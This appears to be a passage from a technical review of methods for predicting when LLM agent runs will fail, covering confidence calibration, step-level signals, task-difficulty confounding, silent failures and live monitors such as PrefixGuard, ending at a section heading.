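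The baselines are the agent's stated confidence, the average token confidence of the last step, and the average over all steps. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the two averages by temperature scaling, which uses one fitted number to make all the confidences less extreme.

| Method | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | HLE AUROC | HLE ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.121 | 0.593 | 0.454 | 0.614 | 0.656 |
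| Last step | 0.699 | 0.101 | 0.614 | 0.424 | 0.604 | 0.686 |
| Last step, scaled | 0.698 | 0.071 | 0.610 | 0.139 | 0.628 | 0.436 |
| All steps | 0.692 | 0.110 | 0.649 | 0.414 | 0.551 | 0.685 |
| All steps, scaled | 0.691 | 0.077 | 0.643 | 0.136 | 0.570 | 0.433 |
| HTC-Full | 0.727 | 0.075 | 0.704 | 0.124 | 0.617 | 0.072 |
| HTC-Reduced | 0.752 | 0.068 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.644 | 0.031 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, HTC-Reduced ranks runs better than the best baseline, by 0.05 to 0.06 AUROC. On HLE its lead is only 0.016, and HTC-Full does worse than the scaled last step. But calibration improves most on HLE, where ECE falls from 0.433 to 0.031.

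Judging by the scores, probably only about a tenth of the HLE runs succeeded. If so, a constant forecast of 10% would be well calibrated, like the constant 50% in the earlier example, and would have a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.090 for HTC-Reduced. Temperature scaling cannot produce such a forecast, because in its usual form it pulls confidences towards 0.5 but never past it. It can lower 0.8 to 0.51, but not to 0.1. The logistic model has an intercept, which can lower all its predictions together.

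So most of the calibration gain on HLE probably comes from learning that the agent nearly always fails there. This helps an operator who would otherwise see confidences of around 80%, but it does little to identify the few runs that succeed. HTC's estimate of a 5.2% chance of success for the folk-song run is also less impressive, because most runs on that benchmark warranted a low estimate.

Even HTC's small lead in ranking is uncertain, because it is smaller than an accidental change in the AUROC of last-step confidence. That AUROC rose from 0.604 to 0.628 after temperature scaling, although a single temperature cannot change the order of the runs. It probably rose because cross-validation fitted a different temperature to each part of the data.

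GAIA, a set of tasks that require browsing, reading files and combining tools, is closer to what companies use agents for. On its 165 validation tasks, HTC-Reduced reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.607 for last-step confidence. All of these results come from training and testing on the same benchmark, and a calibrator often does worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

### Which features mattered

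On SimpleQA, the useful features were spread fairly evenly across change, stability and position. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent can fail there while searching, combining the results or answering. On GPQA, the weight was concentrated on the first and last steps, especially the last. An unsteady conclusion after long reasoning was a strong sign of failure.

They also pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks and trained the model on one family at a time:

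| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Structure only (5) | 0.783 |
| Change across steps only (19) | 0.794 |
| First and last positions only (14) | 0.823 |
| Stability only (10) | 0.828 |
| All 48 | 0.843 |

The structure features require only the numbers of steps and tokens, not probabilities. Adding the other 43 features raised the AUROC by 0.06, a rough estimate of how much token confidence adds beyond length.

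The feature families overlap, however. One of the stability features is the average entropy of a step, and entropy as Zhang and colleagues define it grows with the number of tokens. A step with ten tokens of equal confidence has an entropy of 2.3, and one with a hundred has 4.6. Average step entropy was among the five features with the largest weights more often than any other feature, so some of the apparent confidence signal may come from step length.

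Pooling benchmarks also makes the task easier, because the agent succeeds far more often on some than on others, and a model can score well partly by identifying which benchmark a run came from. On a single benchmark, HTC never exceeded 0.816.

### Why step confidences cannot be multiplied

If a run needs every step to succeed, multiplying the steps' chances of success gives the run's chance when the steps are independent. Suppose that each of two steps succeeds in 80 out of 100 runs. Multiplying gives 64 successful runs, which is correct only if the two steps are independent. If both steps fail in the same 20 runs, 80 runs succeed, and if they fail in different runs, only 60 do.

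Both steps can have perfectly calibrated confidence in all of these cases, since 80% is the right figure for each. What matters is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

P(both succeed) = 0.64 + 0.16ρ

The range of possible success rates for a whole run widens with more steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, multiplying the rates gives a 36% chance that all 20 succeed, but the true chance could be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

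There is a correct way to multiply. It replaces each step's average success rate with its success rate in runs where every earlier step succeeded. Write pₖ for the average rate at step k, qₖ for the rate after a clean start, and Rₖ₋₁ for the share of runs with a clean start. Lin and colleagues show that

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

where ρₖ is the correlation between a clean start and success at step k. The last factor is 0.5 when 80% of runs have a clean start and 2 when only 20% do. The same correlation therefore matters four times as much late in a difficult task as it does early on.

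Lin and colleagues measured the gap in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores. An agent running Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 games, of up to 50 steps each. ALFWorld includes a planner that can work out the remaining steps to the goal from any position, and the researchers counted a step as correct if it did not make that plan longer.

At step 20, the product of the average success rates was 0.490, but the actual rate of reaching that step without a mistake was 0.622. By step 50, the product was 0.139 and the actual rate was 0.274. The correlation between steps was small, at 0.079 across all runs and 0.035 among attempts at the same game. Part of this correlation therefore reflects game difficulty, since an agent that has made no mistake so far is more likely to be playing an easy game.

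These calculations assume that one wrong step makes the task fail. Agents that retry or change their plan can recover, so multiplying their step success rates doesn't give their chance of completing the task.

Multiplying an agent's own confidences can cause the opposite error, an overestimate of the chance that every step is right. If an agent states 90% confidence at each of four independent steps but is right 75% of the time, the product is 66% and the true figure is 32%. Lin and colleagues tested this with chains of four unrelated questions. Calibration errors of 0.16–0.20 on single questions grew to 0.36–0.53 on whole chains. In the one condition where the steps were measurably correlated, overconfidence at each step accounted for an error of 0.468 and the correlation for 0.048.

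### Stated confidence against a step counter

An agent can also estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed, which avoids the multiplication. Lin and colleagues asked for this estimate at every step and compared it with a logistic model that received only the step number:

| Agent and task | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of step number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 |
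| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 |

On ALFWorld, the step number did much better, because successful runs there end early while failing runs continue towards the 50-step limit. A run still going at step 40 is probably failing. For Qwen, the easiest kind of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. Llama's estimates were misleading, because it tended to state higher confidence at steps from runs that failed.

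The comparison is somewhat biased against stated confidence. Each AUROC treats every step of every run as a separate forecast, so a method can raise its score by distinguishing step 40 of one run from step 5 of another. The step counter gives two runs at step 20 the same score, so it can't help an operator watching many runs at the same stage identify which ones are in trouble.

The signals ranked differently on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Two-thirds of Qwen2.5-32B's 300 runs there took exactly three steps, so the step number was of little use for telling runs apart. Stated confidence ranked runs slightly better, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions, the step number's score fell to 0.495 and stated confidence was clearly better.

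In all four cases, stated confidence became too high late in the run. The table shows average stated confidence minus the actual success rate:

| Agent and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 |

The last figure is based on only 13 steps. Some of the pattern would arise even if an agent gave the same estimate throughout, because as successful runs finish, failing runs make up a larger share of those that remain. The agents did not lower their estimates enough to account for this.

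An average over all steps can hide overconfidence at late steps. Qwen2.5-32B's estimates were too low early and too high late, and these errors partly cancelled. Lin and colleagues applied a single correction to all steps, which reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the late overconfidence. For Llama on ALFWorld, the same kind of correction brought the error below 0.001 by giving nearly every step the average success rate of 11%. The corrected estimates had an AUROC of 0.498, so they separated successes from failures no better than chance.

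Throughout the ALFWorld runs, both agents' individual steps were correct more often than their stated confidence implied, even late in a run, when the agents were far too optimistic about the outcome of the task. But this confidence gave little warning of their first mistakes, since at the first wrong step it still averaged 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama.

In about 60% of the runs with a mistake, the agent later returned to a position as close to the goal as before. Only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps spent undoing the mistake, although games in which agents make mistakes are probably also harder to finish.

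### Weighting the worst steps

Simple averages of confidence work less well on customer service tasks. Oh and colleagues averaged three uncertainty measures over the turns of τ²-bench runs. For GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, the AUROCs were 0.597 for the log-probability of the text, 0.580 for entropy and 0.575 for stated confidence. For Kimi-K2.5 they were 0.469, 0.468 and 0.523, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

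Confidence signals at each step may help because a single bad step can make a run fail, and an average can hide that step. For example, one ten-step run might have nine steps with a risk score of 0.2 and one with 0.9, while another scores 0.3 at every step. The second run looks riskier on average (0.30 against 0.27), although only the first contains a serious warning.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, designed a score around this idea. TRACER computes up to four signals at each step:

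- **Surprisal.** This is the average of −log p over a message's tokens, where p is a token's probability. It leaves out common words such as "the", purely numeric tokens and tokens that were very easy to predict.
- **Repetition.** TRACER compares each agent message with the recent ones in two ways, by similarity of meaning and by the share of words in common, and multiplies the results. An agent that checks several orders in turn will write messages with similar meanings but different names, so it scores lower than one stuck in a loop.
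- **Tool coherence.** This is the distance in meaning between a tool call and the result it returned.
- **User coherence.** This is the same distance between the agent's message and the customer's reply.

The signals have different weights, and the risk of a step is the largest weighted signal, so a loop can raise the risk even when the agent's words are highly probable. The score for the run then combines the worst steps with the single worst:

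TRACER = (1 − w) × (average of the worst steps) + w × (worst step)

If w is 0.5 and the top fifth of steps count as the worst, the first of the two example runs scores 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725. The second still scores 0.3, so their order is reversed.

Tayebati and colleagues compared TRACER with four other uncertainty scores on τ²-bench, including entropy and the agent's own confidence. The table gives the AUROC of TRACER followed by that of the best alternative:

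| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.735 / 0.603 | 0.673 / 0.556 | 0.691 / 0.651 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.725 / 0.666 | 0.707 / 0.533 | 0.809 / 0.673 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.742 / 0.541 | 0.689 / 0.620 | 0.765 / 0.686 |

TRACER is best in all nine cases, by an average of 0.11. The abstract's "up to 37.1%" is a relative gain, from 0.541 to 0.742. Tayebati and colleagues tuned TRACER's five adjustable settings on separate runs, so some of its advantage may come from being fitted to this benchmark.

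These results don't isolate the benefit of focusing on the worst steps. Tayebati and colleagues tested other ways of combining the signals within a step. Taking the largest signal beat adding the signals up in all nine cases, but by 0.03 or less in eight of them. This test doesn't compare the worst steps of a run with the average of all its steps.

Much of TRACER's information also comes from the customer's side of the conversation. With only the agent's signals, its AUROC fell to between 0.579 and 0.692. The simulated customer's messages can have token probabilities, but a human customer's do not, so an operator with human customers would have to do without that part of the score.

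The signals can also miss failures. Ignoring numeric tokens can hide uncertainty about a price, a date or an order number. The coherence signal measures similarity of meaning, so a forbidden change that goes through normally can still score as coherent.

### The choice of rule

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested how much the method of combining step scores matters. They ran five models on τ²-bench and on BFCL-v4, another set of tool-use tasks, and computed three token-probability scores for each turn. As the overall score, they used the first turn's score, the last turn's, the average across turns or the score of the least confident turn.

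For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, one score had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over the run and 0.228 when taken from the first turn. Of the 240 combinations of score, rule, model and benchmark, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5.

Using the least confident turn, which is close to TRACER's approach, was no more reliable. For GPT-4o mini it gave 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. The samples are small (only 12 telecom runs succeeded), so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an operator who chose a rule by testing it on one kind of task could get a detector that ranks runs backwards on another.

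Bouchard and Chauhan also tested methods that do not use the probabilities of the original run. In self-assessment, the model reads the transcript and judges whether the run succeeded. In consistency checks, the agent attempts the task three more times, and the detector measures how closely the new runs match the original. For example, if one run looks up a booking and updates it, and another looks it up and transfers the customer, the two share one of three kinds of action, so their agreement is 1/3.

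| Method | Extra work for each run | Average of best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement of final messages | Three more runs | 0.603 |
| Agreement of actions | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement of outcomes, judged by a second model | Three more runs and three model calls | 0.686 |

Each average uses the best variant for each model and benchmark, chosen after seeing the results. This inflates the average for token probabilities most, because they had the most variants.

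Self-assessment takes little compute and usually works better than token probabilities, but neither is reliable. Bouchard and Chauhan used the probability that the model gave to the answer "True" as the confidence score. Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on BFCL-v4, but ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks, depending on the model.

Consistency checks use several times as much compute as the original run, and they are risky outside a simulation because, as Lin and colleagues point out, repeating a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment. Agreement can also mean that an agent fails the same way each time. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs, and judged agreement between outcomes had an AUROC of 0.34.

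## Do the features detect failure, or only hard tasks and long runs?

Many of the AUROCs reported so far compare runs on different tasks, and some compare different agents. Run length is the clearest example of a feature that can score well on such data just because its value is higher on hard tasks, even if it doesn't help detect whether a particular attempt is going wrong.

### Why failed runs look longer

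In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) measured the runs of three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, another selection of tasks from the same source. They counted each thought, action and result separately, so their totals are up to three times the number of steps as defined here.

| Agent | Tasks | Average length, successes | Average length, failures | Difference |
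|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Lite | 61 | 80 | +31.0% |
| SWE-agent | Lite | 158 | 178 | +12.6% |
| Prometheus | Lite | 87 | 136 | +56.6% |
| OpenHands | Verified | 54 | 99 | +82.5% |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 152 | 180 | +18.5% |
| Prometheus | Verified | 147 | 221 | +50.7% |

Failed runs were longer in all six cases, though lengths varied widely within each group. Under the same normal-curve assumption as before, length alone would have an AUROC of about 0.69 for OpenHands on Verified and 0.64 for SWE-agent. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that stopping runs early could save computation on attempts that would fail anyway. But they did not control for task difficulty, which can produce this pattern by itself.

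Suppose that an agent makes 100 attempts at an easy task and 100 at a hard one:

| Task | Successes | Average steps | Failures | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 22 | 10 | 20 |
| Hard | 10 | 44 | 90 | 40 |
| Both | 100 | 24.2 | 100 | 38 |

On each task, failed runs are shorter on average than successful ones. When the two tasks are pooled, failed runs are much longer on average, because most failures come from the hard task, where every run is long. If each run had the average length for its group, a detector that scored longer runs as more likely to fail would have an AUROC of 0.81 on the pooled runs and 0 on either task alone.

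Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Difficulty is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the feature and the outcome. An operator who stopped this agent's longest runs would mostly stop runs on the hard task, and among those would stop the successful ones first.

### Fixing the agent or fixing the task

Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same kind of reversal in real runs. Apart from a few missing runs, each of their 19 agents attempted all 500 tasks once, so they could hold either the agent or the task constant.

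For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than the same agent's successful runs. The difference ranged from 14.0% for OpenHands with GPT-5 to 111.9% for SWE-agent with a 32-billion-parameter model. But every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so its failures may have been longer because they came from harder tasks.

Mehtiyev and Assunção held the task constant by comparing agents that failed with agents that succeeded on the same task. They excluded 55 tasks that no agent solved and 29 that every agent solved, which left 416. In this comparison, failed runs were shorter, averaging 39.6 steps against 44.0 for successful runs. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%).

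This does not show that longer runs are better, because comparing runs on the same task does not control for the agent's ability. The agents' success rates ranged from 15% to 79%, and the few agents that succeed on a hard task will mostly be strong ones. If strong agents generally read more code and run more tests, the successful runs will be longer even if no agent improves its own chances by taking more steps.

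Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that length alone should not serve as a warning sign. They instead recommend features such as early editing and the amount of checking, but they also did not control for agent ability in the correlations behind that advice. A monitor that flagged early editing would flag every run by Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent, including the 15% that succeed.

Difficulty also has no simple measure that researchers could adjust for. The size of the reference patch is only moderately related to how hard a task is for agents (correlation −0.38). Twelve of the tasks that no agent solved need at most ten changes in a single file, and human annotators estimated that each would take less than an hour. One is a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that doubles a figure's resolution each time a user saves and reloads it. The error is in the code that saves the figure, and the fix takes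 three lines, but the best agent spent 61 steps on the task and edited four files of display code. Researchers who matched tasks by patch size would class this one as easy.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

When an agent attempts the same task several times, researchers can compare its failed and successful runs while holding both the agent and the task constant. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analyses public collections of such repeated attempts. It reports the usual pooled AUROC and a within-task AUROC, which compares a failed run only with successful runs by the same model on the same task.

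Their opening example uses two Django bugs. An agent solved the first in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A forecaster that never reads a trajectory and gives every run the failure rate of its task, 0.1 or 0.9, has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its within-task AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all runs of the same task the same score.

The two measures are related by

A(pooled) = w × A(within) + (1 − w) × A(across)

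where w is the share of failure–success pairs that come from the same model and task, and A(across) is the AUROC on all other pairs. The Django runs form 100 pairs, of which 18 are within a task, so w is 0.18. The forecaster gets 81 of the other 82 pairs right, and 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

With thousands of tasks, w is close to zero. In 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three Llama 3 models, it was 0.00025. Improving a detector from guessing to perfect accuracy within tasks, with nothing else changed, would raise its pooled AUROC by about 0.0001. A pooled score on data like these cannot show whether a detector distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

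Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained detectors on the kinds of feature described earlier, such as error counts, repetition, message lengths, tool variety and the words used, and tested the detectors on tasks that were not in the training data. The table compares them with a forecaster that uses only the failure rate for the same model and task. A turn is one message from the agent.

| Runs | Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
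|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, three Llama 3 models | Failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| | First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| | First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Failure rate only | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |

On the OpenHands runs, the features did not detectably help predict which attempt at a task would fail, even after 20 turns. On the SWE-agent runs they helped somewhat, and they helped more at later turns. But part of that increase could come from the change in which runs remain, since the 20-turn figure covers only 35,554 runs, compared with 77,951 at five turns.

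Features of the complete trajectory helped somewhat in detecting failure on LiveClawBench, a benchmark on which 17 models attempted tasks in ten domains. Their within-task AUROC was 0.587, and adding them to the failure rate of other attempts raised the pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923.

These results do not mean that published detectors get all their accuracy from task difficulty. The failure-rate forecaster needs other attempts at the same task, which an operator with a new task does not have. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from only a bug report's text and project name, the pooled AUROC was about 0.60 for SWE-agent and 0.62 for OpenHands. They also cite an earlier predictor that used richer information about each task and made its predictions before the agent started work. It reached 0.841 on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks.

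The risk is greater when a study splits runs at random, as Cho and colleagues did. On τ²-bench retail and telecom tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the failure rate of other attempts at the same task, used alone, predicted failure with a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent settings. A detector can therefore get a high pooled score on that benchmark without reading the run.

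A within-task comparison can only use tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Such tasks made up 22% of model-task pairs in the SWE-agent data and 28% in the OpenHands data. The comparison leaves out tasks the agent always fails, but an operator would still want to know about those failures, and a detector that recognises hard tasks could help.

### A difference that remains

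One behavioural feature differs between attempts by the same model at the same task. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) studied Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models attempted each of 108 tasks three times. The tasks involve applications such as calendars, online shops and databases. In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, some attempts succeeded and others failed.

Lee first identified each task's usual tools, defined as those that more than half of the successful runs used. To avoid comparing a model with itself, this calculation left out the model's whole family. Each run then received a score for its overlap with the usual tools:

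overlap = (usual tools that the run used) / (all tools that are usual, used by the run, or both)

If the usual tools are search, read, write and send, and a run uses search, read, write and delete, the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. Leaving out a usual tool or adding an unusual one lowers the score.

Overlap was 0.060 higher on average in successful runs than in failed ones, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.077. After Lee controlled for run length, the difference was 0.053, so length does not explain most of it. Still, the difference is small for a detector. Successful runs had the higher overlap in only 59.8% of the 488 combinations Lee could analyse.

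Lee argues from this result that random choices lead an agent away from the usual tools and that this makes it fail. The comparison rules out differences in task and model as explanations, but randomness affects everything an agent does, not just its choice of tools. If an agent misreads a file in one attempt, the error could change both the tools it uses next and the outcome. Lee acknowledges that something unmeasured about a run could affect both.

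The difference in overlap may also be partly a result of failing rather than its cause, because an agent that gives up early never uses the tools needed for the last part of the task. The difference was indistinguishable from zero at 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through a run, and became clear only near the end. An operator can also calculate the overlap only for a task that other agents have already solved several times.

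### Length and silent failures

Run length is also a problem for detectors of silent failure. Naagarajan and Streif compared several detectors on SILENT-Bench, their collection of τ-bench runs. The main test used 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, only 64 of which succeeded. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early.

Counting steps or measuring transcript length requires no training. The text detector measures how much the agent's messages differ in meaning from those in successful runs. Loop detection combines measures of repeated tool calls and repeated wording. The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, read each transcript and gave a probability that the run had failed.

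The last detector uses the agent's hidden states. Before each action, it takes the activation vector h, which has d numbers, and compares it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number in successful runs:

z = √( (1/d) × Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² )

A step that looks typical of successful runs has a z of about 1. The score for the run is its largest z.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
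|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text similarity | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Loop detection | 0.670 | not reported | not reported |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Hidden states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Counting steps beat every detector except the one based on hidden states, but length is not a reliable signal across tasks. Agents that failed airline tasks tended to work longer before giving up, whereas failed retail runs had slightly shorter transcripts than successful ones, so flagging long retail transcripts would do slightly worse than guessing. The retail figures are uncertain because only 18 of the 460 retail runs succeeded.

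Pooling domains can lower a feature's AUROC as well as raise it. Text similarity has an AUROC of 0.694 on airline tasks and 0.612 on retail tasks, but only 0.551 on both together. This can happen when typical similarity scores differ between domains, so that a successful run in one looks more unusual than a failed run in the other.

To remove the effect of length, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line that predicts each run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length, then subtracted the prediction from the score and recalculated the AUROC. For the hidden-state score, the AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, which removed more than a third of its margin over guessing (0.5).

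Taking the largest value of z over a run may account for some of that loss, because a longer run has more chances to produce an extreme value. If each step had an independent 5% chance of looking unusual, 23% of five-step runs and 64% of 20-step runs would contain at least one unusual step, whether or not they failed.

The adjustment may not have removed all of the length effect either, because it used transcript length, and the number of steps predicted failure better. The 95% intervals for the AUROCs of hidden states (0.708–0.857) and the number of steps (0.652–0.777) overlap, and Naagarajan and Streif's pre-specified tests compared hidden states with transcript length and text similarity, not step count. The AUROCs also compare runs from different tasks, so they don't control for task difficulty.

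On arithmetic tasks, hidden states did not always beat transcript length. Naagarajan and Streif tested seven combinations of model and question set in which the agent could use a calculator. Hidden states ranked runs better than length in four combinations, tied in one and did worse in two. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, length scored 0.76 and hidden states scored 0.65.

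Agents that stop early have little to repeat, so the loop detector's check for repeated tool calls found them in only 27% of failed runs, compared with 14% of successful ones.

The judge labelled 99% of runs as failures, and its probabilities were slightly higher for successful runs than for failed ones. It could not inspect the final database, and a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. This test used one model and one prompt, so better judges may exist. But Advani tried five judges with five prompting strategies on τ²-bench, and none had an AUROC above 0.65.

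The text detector's performance depended heavily on which model simulated the customer. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model in that role, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, although the agent and its settings stayed the same. The AUROC for hidden states rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The two sets of runs contain only 21 and 13 successes, but the size of the fall suggests that results with simulated customers may not carry over to real ones.

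Naagarajan and Streif also tested the detectors on runs in which no tool returned an error, which gives a better idea of how well they find silent failures. There were 73 failures and 62 successes, from a slightly different collection of runs. The best detector, which used hidden states, was only modestly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.624 and an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. Text similarity scored 0.582, with an interval that included 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

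### Using the final length before the run has ended

A study can also overstate how well a detector would work during a run by giving it information that is available only afterwards. Total length is a legitimate feature once a run has finished, but a monitor watching a live run can count only the steps taken so far.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of knowing a run's final length, using Qwen2.5-32B's runs on HotpotQA, which were limited to six steps. A model that used only the number of steps so far had an AUROC of 0.562. Adding the final length raised the AUROC to 0.645, higher than the 0.591 for the agent's stated confidence. The Brier score improved from 0.228 to 0.204.

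A run's final length helps detect failure because it partly reveals the outcome. The agent succeeded in 77% of the 201 runs that ended after three steps, but in only 13% of the 15 runs that reached the limit, many of which never produced an answer. If two runs have each completed two steps, and one will stop at step 3 and the other at step 6, a live monitor has the same step count for both. A feature for the proportion of the run completed would be 0.67 for the first and 0.33 for the second, but it can't be calculated until the runs end.

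The leak is larger when the step limit is higher. On ALFWorld, where the limit is 50, the final length raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.768 for the step count alone to 0.985.

A feature can depend on a run's final length even if it doesn't measure length directly. Thakur's error trend compares the first and second halves of a run, and Lee's checkpoints fall at percentages of its length, so neither can be calculated until the run is over. Both are suitable for judging finished runs, but a monitor working during a run would need a version based on a fixed number of recent steps.

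### What a credible test needs

A study that claims to detect failing runs should include several attempts by the same agent at the same task and report the within-task AUROC next to the pooled one. It should also split the data by task, so that no task appears in both the training and test sets.

The number of tasks with mixed outcomes limits how small an effect such a study can find. If a task has F failed and S successful runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of the within-task AUROC for a detector that is only guessing as

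σ = √( Σ F × S × (F + S + 1) / 12 ) / Σ F × S

where the sums run over all tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the true AUROC must be at least about 0.5 + 2.8σ. With 100 tasks and five successes and five failures on each, σ is 0.019 and the smallest detectable AUROC is about 0.55. With 20 such tasks it is about 0.62, so a null result from a small study may simply mean that it had too few runs.

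Any detector should also beat forecasts that ignore what the agent did, such as those based on the task's past failure rate, the task's text, the model's identity or the number of steps so far. On LiveClawBench, the task's domain and difficulty rating alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.726 for features of the run itself.

For live warning, the detector should be tested after a fixed number of steps, such as five or ten, rather than after a fixed fraction of the run. Comparing the same runs at each point would show whether the detector improves as it receives more information. If the set of runs isn't held fixed, short runs drop out and the later scores come from a different set.

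Steps from one run share an outcome, and attempts at one task share its difficulty, so treating them all as independent understates the uncertainty. When Lin and colleagues resampled whole runs but kept the fitted model unchanged, the interval for one estimate's calibration error was 0.018–0.076. Refitting the model on each resample widened it to 0.017–0.133.

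## How early can a monitor warn, and can anyone act on the warning?

A live monitor has to score a run before the outcome is known. The stored runs it learns from usually have only one verdict, recorded at the end, so a researcher must first use that verdict to label every prefix of each run.

### One verdict, many labels

Huang and colleagues use a simple rule. For a run of T steps with outcome y, the label of the prefix ending at step t is

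p = 1 if y = 0 and T − t ≤ H, and p = 0 otherwise

where H is the warning horizon. Take a failed run of ten steps. With H = 3, the prefixes ending at steps 7, 8, 9 and 10 are positive and the first six are negative. With no limit on H, all ten are positive. Every prefix of a successful run is negative, whatever the horizon.

These labels don't show when the agent made its mistake. Suppose the agent deletes a file it needs at step 4. With H = 3, the prefixes ending at steps 4, 5 and 6 still count as negative, although the run is already bound to fail. With no limit, the first three prefixes count as positive, although nothing has gone wrong yet. A short horizon also requires the monitor to predict when the run will end, because a run that is bound to fail but has 30 steps left is a negative example.

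Coding tasks allow a finer label. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) replay an agent's commands in a fresh copy of the project and, after each edit, run the tests that a correct fix should make pass. Using the share of tests passed as a second training target at every step consistently improved their monitor. The method needs tests and an environment where the run can be replayed, which a log of customer conversations lacks.

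### How PrefixGuard works

Huang and colleagues' monitor, PrefixGuard, first turns each step into a record with seven fields: metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. Log formats differ between benchmarks, so a language model looks at twelve sample steps and proposes how to map the log to these fields. The mapping then stays fixed, and the monitor makes no further calls to a language model. It represents the text of each record as 4,096 numbers, calculated from counts of words and word pairs, with more weight on rare ones.

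A small neural network then assigns the step to one of 16 event categories (32 on one benchmark). It learns these categories itself, together with the rest of the monitor, so steps that imply a similar risk of failure tend to share a category even if they use different tools. A recurrent network computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from the category and a short vector summarising the run so far, so the same kind of event can raise the score in one run and leave it low in another.

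To set the alarm threshold, Huang and colleagues record the highest score reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. They use these peaks because a single high score is enough to raise an alarm. With 99 such runs and a 10% limit on false alarms, they set the threshold just above the 90th-lowest peak, so nine of the 99 runs would have raised an alarm.

A risk score gives an operator little idea of what to look for, so PrefixGuard also includes a finite-state model that the operator can inspect. It merges two event histories if their failure rates are similar and remain similar after the same next events, whereas Cho and colleagues merged histories that ended in the same activity. PrefixGuard's finite-state models had between 5 and 32 states on average and kept about 91% of the recurrent network's AUPRC.

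In the picture-messaging example from the first section, the failed run entered an alert state at step 13 and returned to it at step 19, after the agent had tried more repairs. A successful run of the same task stayed in a low-risk state while the agent restored the service. But the states are too coarse to replace the network as an alarm. On SkillsBench with H = 3, they caught 39% of failed runs, compared with 74% for the network.

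### How much warning it gives

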